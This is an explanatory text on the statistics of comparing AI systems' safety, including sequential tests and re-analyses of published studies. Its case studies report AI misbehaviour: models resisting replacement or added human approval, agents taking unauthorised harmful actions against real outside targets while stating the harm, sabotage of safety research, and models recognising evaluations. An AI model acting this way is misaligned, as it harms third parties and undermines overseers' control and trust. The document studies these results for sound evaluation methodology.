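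Using a separate set for each context has two drawbacks in a small evaluation. Each context has fewer cases, so more systems remain in its set. The confidence level also applies to each context on its own, so a claim about all contexts at once needs a Bonferroni correction, which leaves still more systems in each set.

### Stopping when the result is significant

Expensive agent runs tempt evaluators to check the results after every batch and stop as soon as the difference is significant. The table shows how often this finds a difference between two equally safe systems if the evaluators check at equal intervals, each time using all results so far and a threshold of 0.05:

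| Number of checks | Chance of a false difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

The test statistic rises and falls as results arrive. Evaluators who stop as soon as it crosses the significance threshold keep a chance result that later cases would probably have reversed. With no limit on the number of cases, the statistic will eventually cross the threshold even if the systems do not differ.

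Evaluators who plan to check results five times at equal intervals can keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5% by using a significance threshold of about 0.016 at each check. A team monitoring a deployed system has no such schedule, so it needs a method that is valid whenever the team stops.

### A test based on betting

A bettor could start with $1 and, before each discordant case arrives, stake half their money that it will favour B. If it does, their money grows by half, and if it favours A, they lose half. If the systems are equally safe, each bet is fair, so the bettor can't expect to make a profit.

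A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at $20 and have more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This result is called *Ville's inequality*. Evaluators can therefore check after every case and declare B safer as soon as the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false finding.

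For example, after 11 discordant cases that favour B and two that favour A, the bettor has

$$1.5^{11}\times0.5^2=21.6$$

dollars, and the evaluation can stop. More generally, if the loss differential $d_i$ always lies between −1 and 1, the bettor's money after $n$ cases is

$$M_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda_i d_i),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the fraction staked on case $i$. The fraction may depend on earlier results but not on the case itself. To look for a difference in either direction, evaluators can put 50 cents on each system and stop when the two accounts together reach $20.

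#### The price in power

Suppose B is safer and 75% of discordant cases favour it. A one-sided exact test with a fixed number of cases needs 23 discordant cases for 80% power. The betting test needs about 32, roughly 40% more. But it reaches $20 within 19 discordant cases about half the time, so evaluators who can stop early may save money on average.

This comparison favours betting, because one half is the best fraction to stake when 75% of discordant cases favour B. If only 60% did, the best fraction would be one fifth, and staking half each time would lose money in the long run, so the test might never detect the difference. Since evaluators don't know the true share, practical methods adjust the fraction as results arrive, which reduces power somewhat.

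#### Sequential comparisons of forecasts

Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, use the same principle to build *confidence sequences*, which are intervals updated after every forecast. With 95% probability, every interval in the sequence contains the true average differential up to that point. An ordinary 95% interval has this guarantee only at one time chosen in advance. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, developed sequential tests for forecasts of yes-or-no events. Once both forecasters have stated their probabilities, the difference between their scores can take only two values, so the bettor knows the largest possible loss.

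The two methods test different claims. Henzi and Ziegel's null hypothesis is that one forecaster is at least as good as the other at every step, so rejecting it may mean only that the other was better for part of the period. Choe and Ramdas estimate the average differential over the whole period, which can be close to zero even if each forecaster was better for a long time. For two frozen systems and independently drawn cases, the expected differential is the same at every step, so a system that is better at one step is also better on average.

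These methods do not require independent cases, but dependence still affects what the result means. Choe and Ramdas average the differentials expected at each step given all earlier results. If a jailbreak works only on A and users copy it for a week, A's failures on the later copies are predictable and count fully in that average. The interval correctly describes the period, but it does not show that A would be less safe during the next wave of attacks. Evaluators who want to make that wider claim should bet on whole waves or templates rather than single requests.

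Sequential methods can also compare more than two systems. Bauer and Kazak cite work by Arnold and colleagues that updates a model confidence set as new data arrive.

### Tuning a system on the evaluation that judges it

Developers often try many prompts, safeguards or training settings and keep the version with the best score. If they report that score as the result, it has the same bias as the top score on a leaderboard, but readers see only one entry.

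Suppose a developer tries 50 variants that are all exactly as safe as a competitor, and any two systems' losses have a correlation of 0.5. In a large evaluation, the best variant will appear significantly safer than the competitor about 32% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single variant chosen in advance. An outside analyst who sees only the best variant's results cannot correct for the other 49 comparisons.

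A developer who keeps complete records can use the reality check, with the competitor as the benchmark. White shows that the test requires storing only the largest statistic so far, the largest value from each bootstrap draw, and the random seed that reproduces the draws. Another team can then add its own variants to the same search without seeing the earlier results case by case, as long as every team also records its failed attempts.

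This correction accounts for luck in choosing among variants, but not for changes aimed at the test cases. If developers read the failures and write a rule for each one, the system becomes safer on those cases, and every later test on them will correctly show an improvement. The improvement may not extend to similar cases that nobody has written yet. A model confidence set has the same limitation. Bauer describes a study by Aparicio and López de Prado in which the trading strategies that survived the procedure did significantly worse on new data than on the data used to select them.

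The comparison is also unfair if only one developer had access to the cases. It is safest to use one set of cases for development and keep another, from different sources, for a single final comparison. Once developers have changed the system in response to results on the final set, that set becomes development data, and the next comparison needs new cases.

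## Published comparisons of AI systems and what their data support

A comparison of AI systems can include thousands of answers but very few independent cases. Some published studies report enough detail for readers to count the cases and repeat the main test. The main finding often still holds, but it may apply to a narrower question than the headline suggests.

### Three models and ten prompts

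*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* compares versions of the language model Qwen3.5-35B that differ in their *constitution*, a set of written principles the model uses to criticise and revise its own training answers. The Virtuous model's constitution draws on Aristotle's ethics, and the Subordinate model's constitution requires it to defer to human authority. A third model has a minimal constitution of one sentence, such as "Be virtuous."

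In one test, the model acts as a company's email agent. An expert at the company has warned in writing that a plan is illegal or unsafe, but managers have overruled the expert and told the agent to authorise the plan. The test has ten such prompts, and each model answered every prompt 240 or 270 times. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Plan | Virtuous | Minimal | Subordinate | Subordinate minus Virtuous (points) |
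|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful deduction from drivers' pay | 4.1% | 9.3% | 70.7% | 66.6 |
| Entering a former client's network | 0.0% | 0.8% | 28.8% | 28.8 |
| Recording employees' private accounts | 2.6% | 4.1% | 67.4% | 64.8 |
| Exporting a restricted chemical | 3.3% | 7.1% | 69.6% | 66.3 |
| Selling contaminated food | 1.7% | 2.5% | 52.9% | 51.2 |
| Misreporting a study to a regulator | 2.9% | 4.6% | 65.4% | 62.5 |
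| Filing comments in other people's names | 3.8% | 6.2% | 63.3% | 59.5 |
| Shipping a dryer that catches fire | 6.7% | 5.4% | 58.8% | 52.1 |
| Launching a drug despite a safety signal | 48.3% | 37.1% | 85.0% | 36.7 |
| Selling users' private conversations | 12.9% | 10.8% | 66.2% | 53.3 |

Tested one prompt at a time, the difference between the Virtuous and Subordinate models has p-values from about $10^{-17}$ to $10^{-57}$. The pooled p-value is much larger, about $3\times10^{-7}$, even though it uses all the data. A single-prompt test asks whether the models would still differ if they answered that prompt again. The pooled test asks whether they would differ on other prompts of the same kind, so it treats each prompt as one case. The ten differences average 54.2 points with a standard deviation of 12.8, which gives a paired t-statistic of

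$$t=\frac{54.2}{12.8/\sqrt{10}}=13.4$$

with nine degrees of freedom. The standard error is 4.0 points, and the 95% interval runs from 45 to 63 points. Treating all 2,460 answers per model as independent would give a standard error of only 1.1 points. The conclusion does not depend on the t-test either. All ten differences have the same sign, which alone gives a p-value of 0.002.

Variation among repeated answers accounts for only about 7% of the variance between the ten differences. With a tenth as many answers, the standard error would have risen from 4.0 points to about 5.1. Using twenty prompts with half as many answers each would have reduced it to about 3.0 points.

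The choice of unit matters more in the comparison of the Virtuous and minimal models, whose average rates are almost the same. The pooled p-value is 0.91, with a 95% interval for the difference of about 3 points either way. Yet in two single-prompt tests with p-values below 0.05, the Virtuous model did better on drivers' pay (p = 0.016) and the minimal model on the drug launch (p = 0.013). Neither difference is significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten prompts.

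Adding the chi-square statistics for the ten prompts gives a joint test of whether the two models differ on any of them. The total is 22.1 with ten degrees of freedom, for a p-value of about 0.015. The models therefore probably behave differently on some of these prompts, although the data don't show that either is safer on average. The evidence is modest because nobody planned the joint test in advance and the chi-square approximation is rough where failures are rare.

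#### From two models to two constitutions

The paper's main claim is about constitutions, so the number of training runs matters as well as the number of prompts. The two Qwen models in the comparison come from one training run each, but two other pairs of models differ in the same direction. Qwen models trained on half as much data authorised the plans 9% and 56% of the time. Versions of a larger model, Mistral-Large, did so 63% and 83% of the time, an average difference of 20 points with a 95% interval from 9 to 31.

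The data therefore support the direction of the effect well, but not its size. The Virtuous version of Mistral-Large authorised harmful plans as often as the Subordinate version of Qwen, so the choice of base model and training procedure can matter as much as the constitution. On one of the ten prompts, about selling users' conversations, the Subordinate version of Mistral-Large did better than the Virtuous one, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

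All ten prompts also follow the same outline of an expert's warning, a manager's decision and an order to the agent, so they are good evidence about that situation but weaker evidence about safety in general. On 300 direct requests for harmful content from HarmBench, the Virtuous Qwen model complied with 9.3% and the Subordinate one with 15.4%. The ranking is the same as on the ten prompts, but the gap is only 6 points. The paper's test, which ignores the pairing, gives a p-value of 0.029.

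### Opposite rankings in two contexts

The ranking reverses when the agent learns of a decision about its own position, such as a plan to replace it or to require human approval for its actions. The Virtuous Qwen model acted against such decisions in 51.2% of its answers, and the Subordinate model did so in 29.3%.

The paper tests this difference on 240 prompts and reports a p-value of about $10^{-43}$. The prompts are less independent than that suggests, because they consist of 30 scenarios with eight versions of the agent's stated goal. The same six companies also appear in all five categories of decision. The published rates are detailed enough to recalculate the result with larger units:

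| Unit | Number of units | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 2,400 | 1.4 | 19 to 25 |
| Scenario | 30 | 1.7 | 18 to 25 |
| Company | 6 | 2.1 | 16 to 27 |

The result holds even with six units, and the Subordinate model had the lower rate in all 30 scenarios. The evidence thus supports the conclusion that the Virtuous model is safer when a company orders something harmful, while the Subordinate model is more likely to accept decisions about itself.

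Whether that acceptance makes a model safer depends on the choice of loss. The main score counts both a polite request for reconsideration and a threat as acting against the decision. Someone who worries only about threats would need a different score. According to the paper, the dispositions it measures would be risky in a far more capable AI, and its results are not a direct recommendation of either constitution.

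In the same test, the judge used an older version of its instructions for the minimal model in 4 of the 30 scenarios. This could have distorted the comparison with the Virtuous model, but without those scenarios the gap only widens from 7.5 points to about 8.

### Comparing a model with itself

Evaluators can also check whether their method finds differences that do not exist. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this for small models that its author fine-tuned on mixtures of correct and harmful medical advice. Its most informative measure is how often a model declines options that would give it more resources, access or influence than its task needs. The evaluation has 30 questions with six paraphrases each. It treats each question and its paraphrases as one unit, resampling whole questions to calculate intervals.

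In the *null test*, each of 40 model configurations answered every prompt twice. Both sets of answers came from the same system, so the true difference was zero. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of the 40 configurations, the number expected by chance. Across this and two other measures, the interval excluded zero in 3 of 120 comparisons. The comparisons share questions and so are not independent, but they show no sign that the intervals are too narrow.

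A method that never found a difference would also pass this test, so the study adds a *positive control*, a comparison in which a difference should exist. The model trained only on harmful advice declined 12 percentage points less often than the model trained only on correct advice (95% interval 8 to 17). A preliminary run had found a drop of about 18 points. The study chose this measure because of its large effect in that run, so a smaller estimate was to be expected on the new questions written for the main experiment.

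The study also reports the smallest difference each comparison would detect with 80% power, which is 2.8 standard errors. For Qwen3.5-9B, this was about 3 points with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the answers varied more and it was 6.5 to 8 points. For a separate set of 35 harmful requests without paraphrases, it was 11 to 23 points, so a finding of "no change" on those requests would be weak evidence that the systems behave the same.

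#### How much change could remain

When the study finds no significant difference, it reports an *equivalence bound*, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. The bound applies the idea of non-inferiority in both directions. With reasoning on, for example, a model trained on data in which three-quarters of the advice was harmful was within 3 points of the model trained on correct advice.

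The author acknowledges two weaknesses in that bound. The first is that the author did not fix an acceptable range before taking the measurements, although an earlier study of the same kind did. The model therefore did not pass a predefined test, but readers can still judge whether a 3-point change would matter to them. The second is that the two models ran on different server instances, and the unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between instances. Allowing for a shift of that size would widen the bound to about 6 points, more than the 5 points the author had treated as "no effect" when planning the experiments.

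The same two models differed by 30 points with reasoning off. The operator chooses this setting before the model responds, so it is a valid context variable, and evaluators could report separate comparisons with reasoning on and off.

*A Calibrated Instrument* also criticises earlier studies that compare very low rates of harmful behaviour. Distinguishing 0.4% from 0.9% with 80% power takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. A widely used evaluation in this field has only eight questions, so thousands of replies would still provide only eight independent cases.

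### Many runs of one scenario

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took harmful, unauthorised actions against people and organisations outside the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, across several models. AISI attributed 17 of the 19 recorded actions to one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to a quotation in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*.

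The 17 actions are not all independent failures, because all 19 came from only ten runs. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of runs for each model. If most of the 122 runs used Mythos 5, it would probably have had most of the harmful actions even if it were no worse than the other models.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used controlled replays. They had models continue from a summary of the original run, taken from just before the most serious action, with simulated tools and no internet access. In some replays, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. They also asked the models directly whether continuing would cause harm.

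| Model | Information in the summary | Did the model continue the harmful action? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 16 additions | In every observed sample |
| Mythos 5 | 16 additions and an explicit instruction not to | In 3 of 25 samples |
| Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Varying numbers of additions | Frequently |
| Opus 5.5 | Varying numbers of additions | In no observed sample |

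The replays give good evidence about what changes behaviour within this scenario. Even if there had been only five samples without the explicit instruction, and Mythos 5 had continued in all five, the difference from 3 of 25 with the instruction would have an exact p-value of about 0.0004. The instruction clearly helped but was not reliable, as the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the remaining failure rate runs from 2.5% to 31%.

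Järviniemi and colleagues also found that six of the seven models often continued in situations where, when asked directly, they answered that continuing would harm real people. For three of these models, the gap between answers and behavior was unclear when the question asked only whether the target was real. At least in this scenario, a good answer to a safety question is therefore poor evidence of what a model will do during a long task.

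#### Why one scenario cannot rank models

Running one scenario more times doesn't show how the difference between two models varies across scenarios. For example, a study that used only the prompt about drivers' pay would have found the Virtuous model safer than the minimal model, and a study that used only the drug launch would have found the opposite. Both would have had at least 240 answers per model and a p-value below 0.02.

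AISI chose this scenario because Mythos 5 had behaved badly in it, which also puts Mythos 5 at a disadvantage in the comparison. The other models started from a summary of Mythos 5's earlier work, including its plan. Their results show what they do after another model has chosen a harmful approach, which they might never have chosen themselves.

Järviniemi and colleagues also caution that Opus 5.5 may have behaved better partly because it was more aware that it was facing an alignment test. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. A low failure rate in a recognisable simulation is weak evidence about real use. Harmful behaviour in such a simulation is stronger evidence, and they advise evaluators to take it seriously even if the model remarks that its surroundings are simulated.

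Separate evidence about Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's investigation of several incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found disregard for evidence and reckless behaviour of varying severity, and was most concerned by the Mythos 5 incident. This second incident makes it less likely that the July scenario was a fluke. But incidents come to light because something went wrong, so they can't replace a sample of scenarios chosen without regard to the results.

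Järviniemi and colleagues therefore built a second evaluation with 100 varied scenarios and eight models. It can support claims that the replays cannot, but it is still fairly small for comparing models that perform similarly. Suppose two models behave differently in 20 of the 100 scenarios. For the difference to be significant under the exact McNemar test, those 20 must split at least 15 to 5, a difference of 10 points. With a Bonferroni correction for all 28 pairs of models, they must split at least 18 to 2, a difference of 16 points.

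### A doubled rate in successive models

Developers and evaluators often express the change from one model to the next as a ratio. AISI tested whether models would undermine AI safety research and found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 did not appear to have the same problem.

A ratio alone does not show how strong the evidence is. If the two models had an equal number of independent cases and failures were rare, four failures against two would give an exact p-value of 0.69. With the same ratio, the p-value would not fall below 0.05 until there were about 28 failures against 14. If the failures came from a few scenarios, even those numbers could be misleading.

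AISI warns that it tested only a limited number of scenarios and that the models may have behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation. The result is a good reason to investigate further, but to compare the models' safety, readers would also need the number of scenarios, the number of runs of each and both models' results on each scenario.

### Twenty models and ten domains

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) covers a wider range of cases, with 25 prompts for each of ten safety policies on subjects such as misinformation, self-harm and privacy. Aymara, the company Contreras represents, sells the software that generated the prompts and evaluated the responses. Contreras checked the automated evaluations against human ratings on a sample of responses.

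The models' average safety scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. Scores differed significantly between models and between domains in an analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages are all equal. The 34-point gap between the best and worst models is far too large to come from the choice of 250 prompts alone.

The exact ranking is much less certain. Twenty models spread over 34 points are on average 1.8 points from their neighbours. In a single paired test with 250 prompts, a difference must be about 5.7 points to be significant, assuming scores near 70% and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results. Most neighbouring models could therefore easily swap places with another set of prompts. Prompts written by the same software from the same policy may also be similar, which would increase the uncertainty.

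Contreras describes language-model safety as dependent on context, and the average domain scores range from 95.7% for misinformation to 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. This range shows that some domains are harder than others, but the best model could still be the same in every domain, because difficulty that raises every model's loss equally leaves their loss differentials unchanged.

To find out whether the ranking changes, an analyst would have to test the *interaction* between models and domains (whether the differences between models vary by domain). A claim about two models in one domain would rest on only 25 prompts. Under the same assumptions, the difference would have to be about 18 points to support such a claim in a domain chosen in advance, or 26 points after a Bonferroni correction for ten domains.

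The overall scores also weight all ten domains equally. Contreras presents the policies as examples that users can replace, not as a complete definition of safety. A company whose chatbot never handles personal data might reasonably give little weight to privacy, which could change its ranking of the models.

### AI forecasters and shared events

ForecastBench and similar benchmarks score the probabilities that AI systems assign to future events once the outcomes are known. The usual loss is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. These benchmarks can include thousands of questions, but the questions often share events and dates.

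Suppose two AI forecasters each answer 500 questions, ten about each of 50 events, and all the questions have the same deadline. The loss differentials have a correlation of 0.3 within each event. This correlation alone gives a design effect of 3.7, so the 500 questions provide about as much information as 135 independent ones.

The shared deadline can matter even more. If one forecaster is generally more optimistic about the economy, an unexpected recession will make it do worse on questions about jobs, share prices and elections at the same time. Suppose this creates a correlation of just 0.02 between questions about different events. The variance of the average differential is then

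$$\frac{\sigma^2}{500}\,\big(1+9\times0.3+490\times0.02\big)=\frac{13.5\,\sigma^2}{500},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single differential. The 500 questions are now worth only 37 independent ones. Adding more events with the same deadline could never raise this above 50. Resampling questions or events would miss most of the problem, since every question in the set shares the same deadline.

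The benchmark needs several rounds of questions with different deadlines. If it publishes 500 questions every two weeks for a year, each with a deadline eight weeks later, an analyst can average the loss differential within each round and apply the Diebold-Mariano test to the 26 averages in time order. Neighbouring rounds share six of their eight weeks, so the averages can be correlated up to three rounds apart. With the wave version of the fixed-smoothing test and its recommended setting, the 5% critical value is 2.78 instead of 1.96. It is higher because the noise has to be estimated from 26 overlapping rounds, even though each forecaster has answered 13,000 questions.

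The forecasters must also answer on the same day with access to the same news. If one system answers a week later, its advantage may come from that week's news. Pairing by question does not remove this problem, because the extra information affects only one system's loss.
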